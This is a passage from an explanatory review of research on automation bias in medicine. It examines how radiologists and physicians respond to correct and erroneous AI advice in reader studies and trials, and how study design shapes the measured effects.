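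If most of the false marks had low scores, readers may have followed the AI in both groups, clearing cancers because the AI showed no mark and clearing healthy women because it showed a low score. They would then have treated the two kinds of mistake the same way. Comparing false marks with low and high scores would test this, because those with high scores should still cause false alarms if readers are following the score.

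Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They add that manufacturers should do this without showing more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds on cases without marks to 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Simply lowering the threshold for showing a mark would let the system catch some of the cancers it had missed, but it would also mark more harmless regions.

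How much each kind of mistake matters also depends on how often it happens. Going by its figures, Google's system missed about eight cancers per 1,000 women, including cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later, and raised about 56 false alarms, whereas Taib's set contains 14 of each. A missed cancer is much more serious for the patient, but even a small tendency to follow false alarms would affect many women.

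### What the eye movements add

For cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixated on the image slightly less often with AI than without it (0.44 times per second compared with 0.47). For false alarms, each fixation was slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56). AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract and Hall report them for the false alarms.

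Taib and colleagues interpret these changes as less thorough searching. Hall quotes them as finding changes only when the AI was wrong, which counts against the idea that readers hurried through every case the second time. But the changes are small. Over a 30-second reading, a drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second means about 13 fixations instead of 14, which seems a small difference to explain missing four or five more of the 14 cancers. The cause could also run the other way, because a reader who notices nothing suspicious has less reason to keep stopping to look.

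Radiologists can also detect cancer more accurately while searching less of the image. RSNA describes an eye-tracking study by J. Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, they spent more time on real lesions and detected cancer more accurately. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that they also looked at less of the breast. Searching less is useful when the AI directs attention to the right place, but dangerous when it has missed the cancer. The effect isn't universal. Readers in the CAD display study, who had boxes drawn on chest X-rays, took longer and looked at more of the lungs.

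### False alarms on brain scans

False marks did increase suspicion in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, the brain scan study by Su Hwan Kim and colleagues. They used 20 scans and the real output of mdbrain, a commercial system that the practice supplying the scans already used routinely. Ten scans had at least one false alarm, and the other ten had only correct findings.

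Fixed order cannot explain this result, because the researchers used a crossover design like that of Twilt and colleagues. But the researchers encouraged readers to trust the system by first showing them five of its correct findings, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

Most of the effect was among the three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience. They recommended a follow-up MRI for 9 of 30 false alarms without the AI and for 21 with it. The number rose from 7 to 9 for the three moderately experienced readers and fell from 8 to 6 for the three very experienced readers. Most of the increases in suspicion involved arteries that the same reader had confidently rated as normal without the AI, so its influence was not limited to doubtful cases.

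The residents also gained the most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm extra scans and missed aneurysms do. Most readers thought missing an aneurysm was far worse than an extra scan.

Experience may explain why false marks had such different effects in the two studies, since Taib's readers had many years of practice. The cases also differed, because Taib's readers had already recalled most of the healthy women without AI, which left little room for more false alarms, while Kim's readers had rated most of the harmless arteries as clearly normal. Low scores could also have reassured Taib's readers, whereas Bernstein's radiologists, who raised more false alarms, saw only the word "Abnormal".

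Kim's study tested only false alarms, but the readers' comments suggest that missed aneurysms might be a greater danger. Many assumed the manufacturer had designed the system to miss as little as possible, and they worried little about what it might overlook. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A radiologist with both attitudes is vulnerable to the AI's misses as well as its false alarms.

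### Whether heatmaps help readers catch mistakes

In Pesapane's study, radiologists followed about half as many wrong recommendations when they also saw a heatmap. But the heatmap session always came last, so they were seeing each mammogram for the third time. They had also seen the AI give many wrong recommendations by then and may have learned to distrust it. Their accuracy on the unaltered mammograms was 90.1% in the last session, compared with 86.2% without AI, so they were still using some of its advice, though practice could also have contributed to the improvement. A group that read with the AI twice without heatmaps would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

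The size of the improvement is also uncertain. When the AI's recommendation came first, the heatmaps reduced the odds of following a wrong recommendation by 62% according to the raw counts, but by an estimated 44% after statistical adjustment. From a starting rate of 36%, the adjusted estimate would mean a fall to about 24% rather than 18%.

A 2024 experiment suggests the opposite. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each judge eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI. According to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, the AI explained its advice either by drawing a box around the suspicious area or by showing similar images from earlier patients.

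| | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the image | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar earlier images | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. They also made physicians accept or reject advice more quickly, whether or not it was right, which the researchers interpret as greater trust. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was only 2.5 points lower with boxes than with similar images. Because the study compared two kinds of explanation, it can't show whether a box is better or worse than no explanation.

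The two experiments may also differ in how well the explanation matched the mistake. Prinster's team designed the boxes to support the simulated AI's advice. Pesapane's team altered the recommended category, but AuntMinnieEurope mentions no change to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, they could have exposed the error, for example when the altered category was suspicious but the heatmap highlighted nothing in particular. A real mistake would lack this clue, because the heatmap would come from the same faulty analysis and might point convincingly to a harmless spot.

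The follow-up by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues fits this explanation, since heatmaps invented to go with the suggestions made no significant difference. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also found that clinicians tend to like such explanations more than they benefit from them. In one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI and 88.5% with the AI and heatmaps. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% changed for the worse.

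In his article on teaching, Pesapane warns that heatmaps show where the AI found something but not why, and that they can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He recommends treating them as a reason to look again and never as reassurance.

A heatmap is even less likely to help with a cancer that the AI has missed, since it may highlight nothing near the tumour. A warning that the AI's reading is unreliable could be more useful, because it could appear even when the AI has found nothing. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on such a system from a radiology conference in December 2026. It had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of negative results were correct. That predictive value would be poor in ordinary screening. About 98% of the women in the evaluation of Google's system had no cancer,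 so clearing everyone would have been right more often. The figure therefore suggests that the warning system was tested on a set with far more cancer than usual. Neither number shows whether radiologists who see the warning catch more of the AI's mistakes.

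## Doctors given chatbot advice with planted errors

A chatbot often gives written reasons for its wrong answers, while an imaging AI usually shows only a mark or a score. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether doctors notice mistakes in written advice by planting errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. All 44 physicians in their randomized trial had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, but those who received the altered advice still scored about 14 percentage points lower than those who received the original.

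### Errors in three of six cases

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had taken a course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians could consult GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

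The errors were in GPT-4o's lists of possible diagnoses, according to Syfrah's listing of the trial. The registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls them "subtle yet clinically significant" and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The researchers put the cases in random order so physicians could not detect a pattern. The trial was single-blind, which normally means participants do not know which group they are in.

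Physicians could choose whether to use ChatGPT and could also consult their usual resources. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the chatbot. The trial therefore measures the effect of making flawed advice available, which is probably smaller than the effect of reading it.

### How much one wrong diagnosis costs

Participating physicians had to give the same kinds of answers as in the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, including three possible diagnoses with evidence and up to three next steps. Three physician graders scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

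| | Unmodified advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The overall score depends heavily on the most likely diagnosis. MedPath lists 18 points for the best answer and 9 for a reasonable alternative, while the other items earn at most one point each. If graders count one finding for and one against each diagnosis, the maximum is 30 points, and a physician who chooses a wrong diagnosis loses 60% of the points.

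The researchers originally planned a different scale. Their April 2025 plan, recorded in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave only two points for the most likely diagnosis. By the same count, the maximum would have been 23 points, so a wrong choice would have removed 9% of the score. The 18-point scale makes sense if the final diagnosis matters most to the patient. But the same mistakes would have lowered the overall score much less on the original scale, so the separate result for the most likely diagnosis is easier to interpret.

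### What the unaltered cases could show

The scores in the table are averages over all six cases, and the preprint's abstract does not report the three altered cases separately from the three on which both groups had the same advice. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in the most likely diagnosis would be about 29 points on the altered cases, or some 19 extra wrong diagnoses out of 66. If only 70% of physicians looked at the advice on the altered cases, the drop among those who did would be about 41 points.

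But the groups may not have done equally well on the unaltered cases. A physician who caught a planted error might have stopped trusting ChatGPT and rejected its good advice on the next case. Then part of the gap came from the unaltered cases, and the errors themselves did less direct damage. Or the physician might have checked everything more carefully and done better. Separate scores for the altered and unaltered cases would help to distinguish these possibilities.

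Unlike the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial compared correct and wrong advice on the same cases, so case difficulty cannot explain the gap. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

### Why the trial cannot say whether training helps

The trial can't show whether 20 hours of training protect physicians from chatbot errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that everyone in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows how large the drop would have been without it. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the damage. If they would have lost 14, as the trained physicians did, it had no effect. If they would have lost only 8, it made physicians more vulnerable, perhaps by making them more comfortable with the chatbot.

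To measure the effect of training, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with unmodified and with altered advice. The effect on susceptibility to errors is a difference between two differences:

(untrained with correct advice − untrained with altered advice) − (trained with correct advice − trained with altered advice)

A positive result would mean that training reduced the damage. The researchers would also have to assign the training at random, because doctors who sign up for a 20-hour course may already be more interested in AI than their colleagues, or trust it more.

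Such a trial would have to be much larger, because the difference between two differences is less certain than either one alone. With 22 physicians in each of four groups and the same precision as in Qazi's trial, researchers could reliably detect a benefit of training only if it changed the drop by about 12 points, nearly all of the 14-point drop in that trial. Another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, can't measure the effect of training either, because all 60 of its participants had also had AI training.

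### A warning based on other models

Qazi's team has since tested a protection in a trial with a comparison group. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) reports on 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of those cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case. Each rating was the average of scores from three LLMs of different families.

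Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which part of the warning helped, since physicians saw all of it or none. The traffic light shows how three other AI systems assessed the particular answer, so it is close to a second opinion and more than a reminder to be careful, though the researchers call it a nudge.

The warnings may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. ChatGPT had not made these mistakes, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. If several models tend to make the same mistake, they could give an answer containing it a green light, and a physician who trusted the light would have even less reason to doubt the answer.

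### Sixty patients who contradict the AI

The physicians in these trials did not learn after each case whether ChatGPT had been right. In practice, doctors sometimes find out what happened to their patients, and they might learn to distrust a system that is often wrong. A study without feedback cannot test whether they would, however many cases it includes.

For *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and analysed data from 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

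The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. It helped moderately in the first experiment (105 doctors) and did nothing in the second (118 doctors). At the end, the doctors rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" |
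|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Doctors' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and rated it about 20 points more effective for them. In the first experiment, about ten more of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients therefore went without a useful drug, and about five of those ten would have recovered with it. In the second experiment, the doctors also believed that a drug with no effect worked.

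### Why the feedback did not expose the labels

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the AI's labels look accurate. They treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other. To discover that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

Even a doctor who made the right comparison had limited evidence. At the average rates of treatment, a doctor in the first experiment saw about 27 treated patients with one label and 17 with the other, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 28 percentage points on the difference in recovery rates. A doctor who began by believing that the labels meant something could reasonably still have believed it after 60 patients.

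The doctors' belief that the useless drug worked is harder to defend. In the second experiment, they treated about 34 patients and left about 26 untreated, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. The margin of error is about 23 points, so this was strong evidence against an effect of 47 or 68 points. But the doctors may have misunderstood the question. Their ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Someone who took "effective" to mean that most treated patients got better would give about this rating without noticing that untreated patients did just as well. That would explain the high ratings but not the 20-point difference between the labels.

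The study also doesn't show how much the doctors learned. They rated the drug only once, after the last patient, and the researchers report the doctors' treatment decisions as averages over the whole session. The doctors might have first expected a difference of 40 points and later halved that estimate, or they might never have changed their minds. Comparing treatment decisions for the first and last 15 patients in each group would be a simple test.

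Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI had been tested, and they are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers argue that the recovery rates should at least have made the ratings more accurate.

Neither experiment with doctors included labels from a person, so it is also unclear whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public using a classification system. In the first experiment with doctors, those who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels noticeably more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a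 human expert.

### The right category and the wrong treatment plan

How much reliance a study finds also depends on which of a doctor's decisions it scores. In October 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reported an experiment that scored 20 radiology residents in Turkey on two decisions. For each of 15 written breast-imaging cases, the residents chose a BI-RADS category and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

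ChatGPT wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the right answers. Each case came with a supposed AI estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. Every case had one version with a suitable estimate and another with an estimate off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case, and the researchers balanced the versions between two groups. As in Qazi's trial, the comparison therefore keeps case difficulty constant, but there was no group without AI.

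| | Right category, correct estimate | Right category, wrong estimate | Right management, correct estimate | Right management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 72.7% | 62.0% | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Early-stage residents | 57.3% | 38.7% | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 88.0% | 85.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage residents, cancers only | 44.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% | 48.0% |

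When only the category was scored, the drop was 10.7 points (interval −0.2 to 21.6), which could be due to chance. When only management was scored, the drop was 16.7 points (6.9 to 26.5), which was significant. The intervals overlap so much that the results don't show a real difference between the two drops. To identify which residents were prone to automation bias, the researchers counted a response if either the category or the management matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This counts at least as much reliance as scoring either one alone.

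Management matters more to patients than category does, because a resident who puts a cancer in too low a category but still orders a biopsy has chosen the right test. With correct estimates, early-stage residents put only 11 of 25 cancers in the right category but chose the right management for 23, so judging them by category alone would have made them look much more dangerous than they were. With wrong estimates, they chose the right management for only 12 of 25.

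The researchers also report that in 18 of the 93 readings (19.4%) where a resident chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, the resident still changed the management to follow the AI. They interpret this to mean that residents stay independent of the AI when classifying a finding but not when they have to act on it.

The figure is weaker evidence than it seems because residents gave no recommendation before seeing the estimate, so any change went unobserved. Some would have chosen the wrong management anyway, as they did in 24 of the 150 readings with a correct estimate. To measure the AI's contribution, we would need to know how many of those 24 also had the right category.

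The other half of the comparison conflicts with the study's totals. The researchers report that residents combined a wrong category with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. But when given wrong estimates, residents chose the right category 93 times and the right management 101 times, so readings with only the management right must outnumber those with only the category right by eight. If 18 readings had only the category right, then 26 had only the management right, or 17% of the 150 readings. These totals don't support the idea that residents more often got the category right and then gave way to the wrong estimate on management.

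The advanced residents hardly changed their answers, and their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 for correct estimates to 1 for wrong ones. The early-stage residents' median confidence fell only from 4 to 3. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong but weren't sure enough to overrule the AI. All the advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so knowledge of the subject may have protected them from the AI's errors, though residents in later years also differ in other ways.

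### Whether persuasive text makes errors harder to catch

The early-stage residents followed a percentage and a short interpretation, so a mistake can mislead people without a long argument, though a good argument might make it more misleading. AuntMinnie describes a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, in which ten readers judged 100 chest images with suggestions from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. The models gave a diagnosis and a written rationale, and their errors were natural, not planted.

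When the rationale was better, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion but more likely to accept a wrong one. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 1.71 times as high with better rationales, which would turn a 30% chance of acceptance into 42%. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a solitary fibrous tumour of the lung's lining as a synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

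However, nobody varied the rationales while keeping the diagnosis the same. A model can write a better case for a wrong diagnosis when the scan resembles that disease, so readers might have accepted the diagnosis even without a rationale. Song's result may therefore partly reflect how plausible the wrong diagnoses were rather than how persuasive the rationales were.

The finding on model confidence has a similar problem. Readers were more likely to respond appropriately, accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, when the model was confident. But a confident model may be right more often, so following it would usually be appropriate. The finding doesn't show that a confidence score helps readers catch a model's confident mistakes. Expertise is the more promising protection, since it roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

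The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, which assigned people to different forms of the AI's output, is better evidence that supporting text does harm when the AI is wrong. Its participants were not experts, but Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians also deferred to an AI, especially when they saw an LLM's explanation before making their own judgement.

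Qazi's first trial shows that physicians can miss mistakes in a chatbot's written advice. It varied only whether the advice contained errors, so it does not show how much the writing contributed to those misses. A direct test would plant the same wrong diagnosis in advice to doctors, with and without a persuasive rationale.

People do respond to mistakes they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers made the tool fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

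The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected failures on easy ones to discourage people more. The bids fell less than the tool's record would justify. Someone who expected it to keep failing at the same rate would value a try at 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. But success also depended on the participants' own prompts, so they had other reasons to bid cautiously.

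Anthis and colleagues measured people's willingness to use the tool, not their ability to catch its mistakes, and a diagram that doesn't match the sketch is easy to spot. Their participants also saw a summary of how often the tool had failed. The doctors who treated 60 fictitious patients never saw such a summary, and they couldn't prove a label wrong from any single patient. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 after the last patient. If a persuasive rationale keeps a doctor from noticing a mistake, the doctor also misses an experience that might have taught them to trust the system less.

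## What a simulated AI can and cannot show

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong output can mislead trained people, but not how often it will do so in a hospital. That rate depends on where the errors come from, how common they are and what readers believe about the advice. In one of the most useful experiments on this, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

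The table compares this experiment with the main ones described earlier.

| Study | Source of the errors | Share wrong | Unaided readings | What readers believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Invented | 2 of 8 cases (25%) | None | Advice from an AI or from a radiologist |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Invented | 12 of 40 (30%), after 10 correct | None | A new AI system |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Invented | 8 of 30 breasts (27%) | None | A real AI |
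| Bernstein and colleagues | Invented | 12 of 90 (13%) | Same readers, always first | Several AI programs, each with an AUC above 0.85 |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Altered | 30% of 200 | Same readers, always first | A real AI, with no mention of changes |
| Qazi and colleagues | Altered | 3 of 6 (50%) | None | Advice from ChatGPT |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Natural, on chosen cases | 20 of 30 cancers missed | Different readers | Software they knew as sensitive |
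| Taib and colleagues | Natural, on chosen cases | 28 of 60 (47%) | Same readers, always first | A commercial AI |
| Su Hwan Kim and colleagues | Natural | False alarms on 10 of 20 scans | Same readers, order varied | A commercial AI, after seeing five correct findings |

Four of the nine studies had no unaided readings, so they can't show how many of the errors the advice caused.

Invented errors may also mislead people more than natural ones. In Bernstein's study, invented errors led radiologists to miss more cancers and raise more false alarms, whereas the natural errors in Taib's study came with more missed cancers but fewer false alarms. This comparison is only suggestive because the studies also differ in their readers and cases.

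### The AI's accuracy is the researchers' choice

When researchers simulate an AI, they choose the AI-only baseline themselves. Dratsch's simulated AI scored 70% because the researchers planted 12 errors, and it would have scored 85% if they had planted six.

The share of wrong suggestions that researchers choose can reverse the result of a comparison. The radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's study were right 64% of the time and the suggestions 73%, so people appeared to make the AI's answers worse. If the researchers had made half the suggestions wrong, and the radiologists had reacted to right and wrong ones as before, the AI would have scored 50% and the radiologists about 53%.

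Giving the invented AI a realistic accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Bernstein and colleagues set their AI's AUC at 0.87, within the 0.864 to 0.937 range they cite for real systems that detect lung nodules and lung cancer. But synergy also depends on whether the person and the AI get different cases wrong, and one of the researchers chose which cases the AI got wrong. Radiologists would have the most room to beat the AI if its errors were all on easy images, and almost none if they were on images that every radiologist misreads.

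Researchers who alter a real system's output can still get a meaningful baseline for the AI alone by scoring its original output. If they also chose the cases for their difficulty or for the AI's mistakes, they need to score the original output on a second set of ordinary cases.

### How the error rate decides who wins

If *e* is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, the accuracy of readers with AI is:

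team accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy with right advice + e × accuracy with wrong advice

The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right 82.3% of the time with right suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, this gives:

0.70 × 82.3% + 0.30 × 45.5% = 71.3%

The AI's score is 70%, so the team narrowly wins. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, the result would be:

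0.95 × 82.3% + 0.05 × 45.5% = 80.5%

The AI alone would score 95%. The radiologists would do better than before but would now trail the AI by more than 14 points. Out of 100 cases, they would correct about two of the AI's five errors and replace about 17 of its 95 right answers with wrong ones.

Writing *R* for accuracy with right advice and *W* for accuracy with wrong advice, the team and the AI are equal when:

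e = (1 − R) / (1 − R + W)

For the very experienced radiologists, the break-even error rate is 0.177/0.632, or 0.28. The team does better than the AI alone only when the AI's error rate is higher than this. The break-even rate is 0.43 for the moderately experienced radiologists and 0.51 for the inexperienced ones, so a team with an inexperienced radiologist would do better than the AI alone only if the AI were wrong more than half the time.

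The same calculation works for a real AI. In Chen's study, radiologists reading prostate scans were right in 80% of readings when the AI was right and in 35% when it was wrong. Their break-even point, the AI error rate at which they would match its accuracy, was about 36%. The AI was wrong in 31% of readings, so the radiologists were slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make human oversight look more valuable than it would be with a better AI. It can also make the AI look more harmful than it would be with fewer errors, as in the calculation for Bansal's book reviews. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge that their 30% error rate is far higher than a deployed system's would be. They present the experiment as evidence of the direction of the bias and whether it can be changed, not how often it occurs in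 practice.

### Whether readers behave the same at every error rate

The calculation assumes that *R* and *W* stay the same when the error rate changes, which is doubtful. Readers who find an AI reliable will probably accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Bernstein and colleagues presume that a more trusted AI misleads radiologists more, but they did not test this, because they gave the same accuracy figure for every supposed program.

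Anthis and colleagues varied the number of errors, but they tested members of the public using a tool for drawing diagrams. People who had seen the tool fail five times in ten bid less than a quarter lower than those who had seen it fail once in ten. These failures were hard to overlook, because participants guessed before each attempt whether the tool would succeed and earned 10 cents if they were right. Readers of scans may adjust even less, since some in Alberdi's study did not notice that their software was missing far more cancers than usual.

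This suggests that *R* and *W* may change little during a short experiment but more over months of use. Separate scores for the unaltered cases in Qazi's trial would be a more direct test with doctors.

The conclusion about a 95% accurate AI does not depend much on the exact rates. Suppose the experienced radiologists trusted it so much that they were right 95% of the time when its advice was right but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. They would score 91%, still below the AI. Even readers who caught all five of its errors in 100 cases would fall behind it if they got more than five of the other 95 cases wrong.

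### Errors on easy and difficult cases

A planted error may be easier to spot than a real one, for example if it contradicts something obvious on the image, or harder, if the researchers have carefully made it plausible. Gaube and colleagues had six additional radiologists check that both right and wrong advice were believable. The harm from wrong advice varied between cases. Results with right and wrong advice differed especially widely for two X-rays that tested known blind spots, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs.

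The difficulty of the case also limits how much harm an error can do. If readers working alone get a case right only 20% of the time, wrong advice can lower their accuracy by at most 20 points. Wrong results lowered the accuracy of Bernstein's radiologists by a similar number of points on the cancers and the healthy images, but they started from a much lower score on the healthy ones. They therefore lost about three in ten of their correct answers on the cancers and seven in ten on the healthy images.

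Real AI errors also seem to matter most when the reader is unsure. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with the output of a commercial system. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, then discussed any that either had flagged. In 57 of the individual readings, a radiologist who had correctly suspected cancer without AI no longer suspected it with AI. In 54 of those 57, the radiologist had originally chosen category 3, the mildest of the suspicious grades.

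Readers would probably have made some of these changes on any second reading. Still, researchers may miss the cases where an AI has the most influence if they plant errors only on clear cases, and may exaggerate its average effect if they plant them only on doubtful ones. They can address both problems by copying errors from real failures, showing each case with both right and wrong output, and reporting the harm separately for cases that unaided readers found easy and difficult.

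### Stories that make the AI believable

Researchers who simulate an AI have to convince participants that it is real. Gaube and colleagues described theirs as a well-trained model whose record was "on par with experts in the field", and used the same words for the supposed radiologist. A doctor who reads few chest X-rays would be sensible to follow such an adviser, so some of what looks like uncritical trust may be a reasonable response to what the researchers said.

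A cover story can also fail, as it did with one of Bernstein's six radiologists, or have side effects. If readers in other experiments had doubts and kept quiet, those experiments may underestimate how much people trust a real system. To encourage effort, Bernstein and colleagues also told the radiologists that two of the researchers would compare the radiologists' performance. No comparison took place, but expecting one could have made the radiologists more careful or more reluctant to contradict the AI.

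Deception cannot explain the whole effect, because a real commercial system also misled Taib's readers. The effect also doesn't seem to require a run of correct suggestions at the start, since Rezazade Mehrizi's radiologists did badly without one. But any reader who expects a commercial system to perform as usual will be unprepared for a set where almost half of its output is wrong. Researchers could ask readers afterwards how accurate they thought the AI was and whether they believed it was real, then report whether the effect varied with that belief.

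### Readings that affect no patient

In a reader study, a false alarm doesn't lead to an unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer doesn't lead to a lawsuit. Real consequences might make radiologists check an AI more carefully or be more afraid to contradict it. A cash bonus did not prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking study, but a bonus is a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could compare results in the laboratory with those in the clinic because all their mammograms came from ordinary screening between 2010 and 2013, and they knew which women the original radiologists had recalled. Half of the 758 women in the set had cancer, but the radiologists in the study did not know this proportion.

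In the original screening, radiologists recalled 232 of the 379 women with cancer and 6 of the 379 healthy women. The radiologists in the study, working without AI, recalled 307 of the women with cancer and 124 of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. The lack of consequences may also have contributed, as may the lack of information about symptoms and earlier biopsies, which the original radiologists had.

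When the study's radiologists saw the AI's output, they recalled 284 women with cancer and 53 healthy women. The AI alone, at a threshold chosen to match radiologists in ordinary screening, flagged 261 women with cancer and 15 healthy women. Seeing the AI's output appears to have reduced the number of cancers the radiologists detected by 23, compared with unaided readings in the laboratory. But they found 52 more cancers than the original radiologists had, with 47 more false alarms.

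An unaided arm in the laboratory therefore does not measure ordinary practice. It is useful for comparing conditions within the experiment if the artificial setting affects them equally, which is uncertain here because the assisted readings always came second.

### Wrong advice labelled as human

Gaube's experiment can test whether readers follow wrong output because it comes from an AI. Radiologists' accuracy was 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors' was 38 points higher. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy, or to how much accuracy depended on the advice being right. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were still much less accurate when that advice was wrong.

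Radiologists were much better than the other doctors at telling right advice from wrong, despite the similar gaps in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if the doctor agreed with a right diagnosis or disagreed with a wrong one, even if the doctor's alternative diagnosis was also wrong. Accuracy in this experiment therefore shows how often doctors accepted each kind of advice. By the published figures, radiologists accepted about 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, while the other doctors accepted about 75% and 62%.

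The gap between a person's accuracy when advice is right and when it is wrong does not by itself show whether their judgement is good or poor. Someone who accepted 70% of all advice at random would score 70% when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, a 40-point gap.

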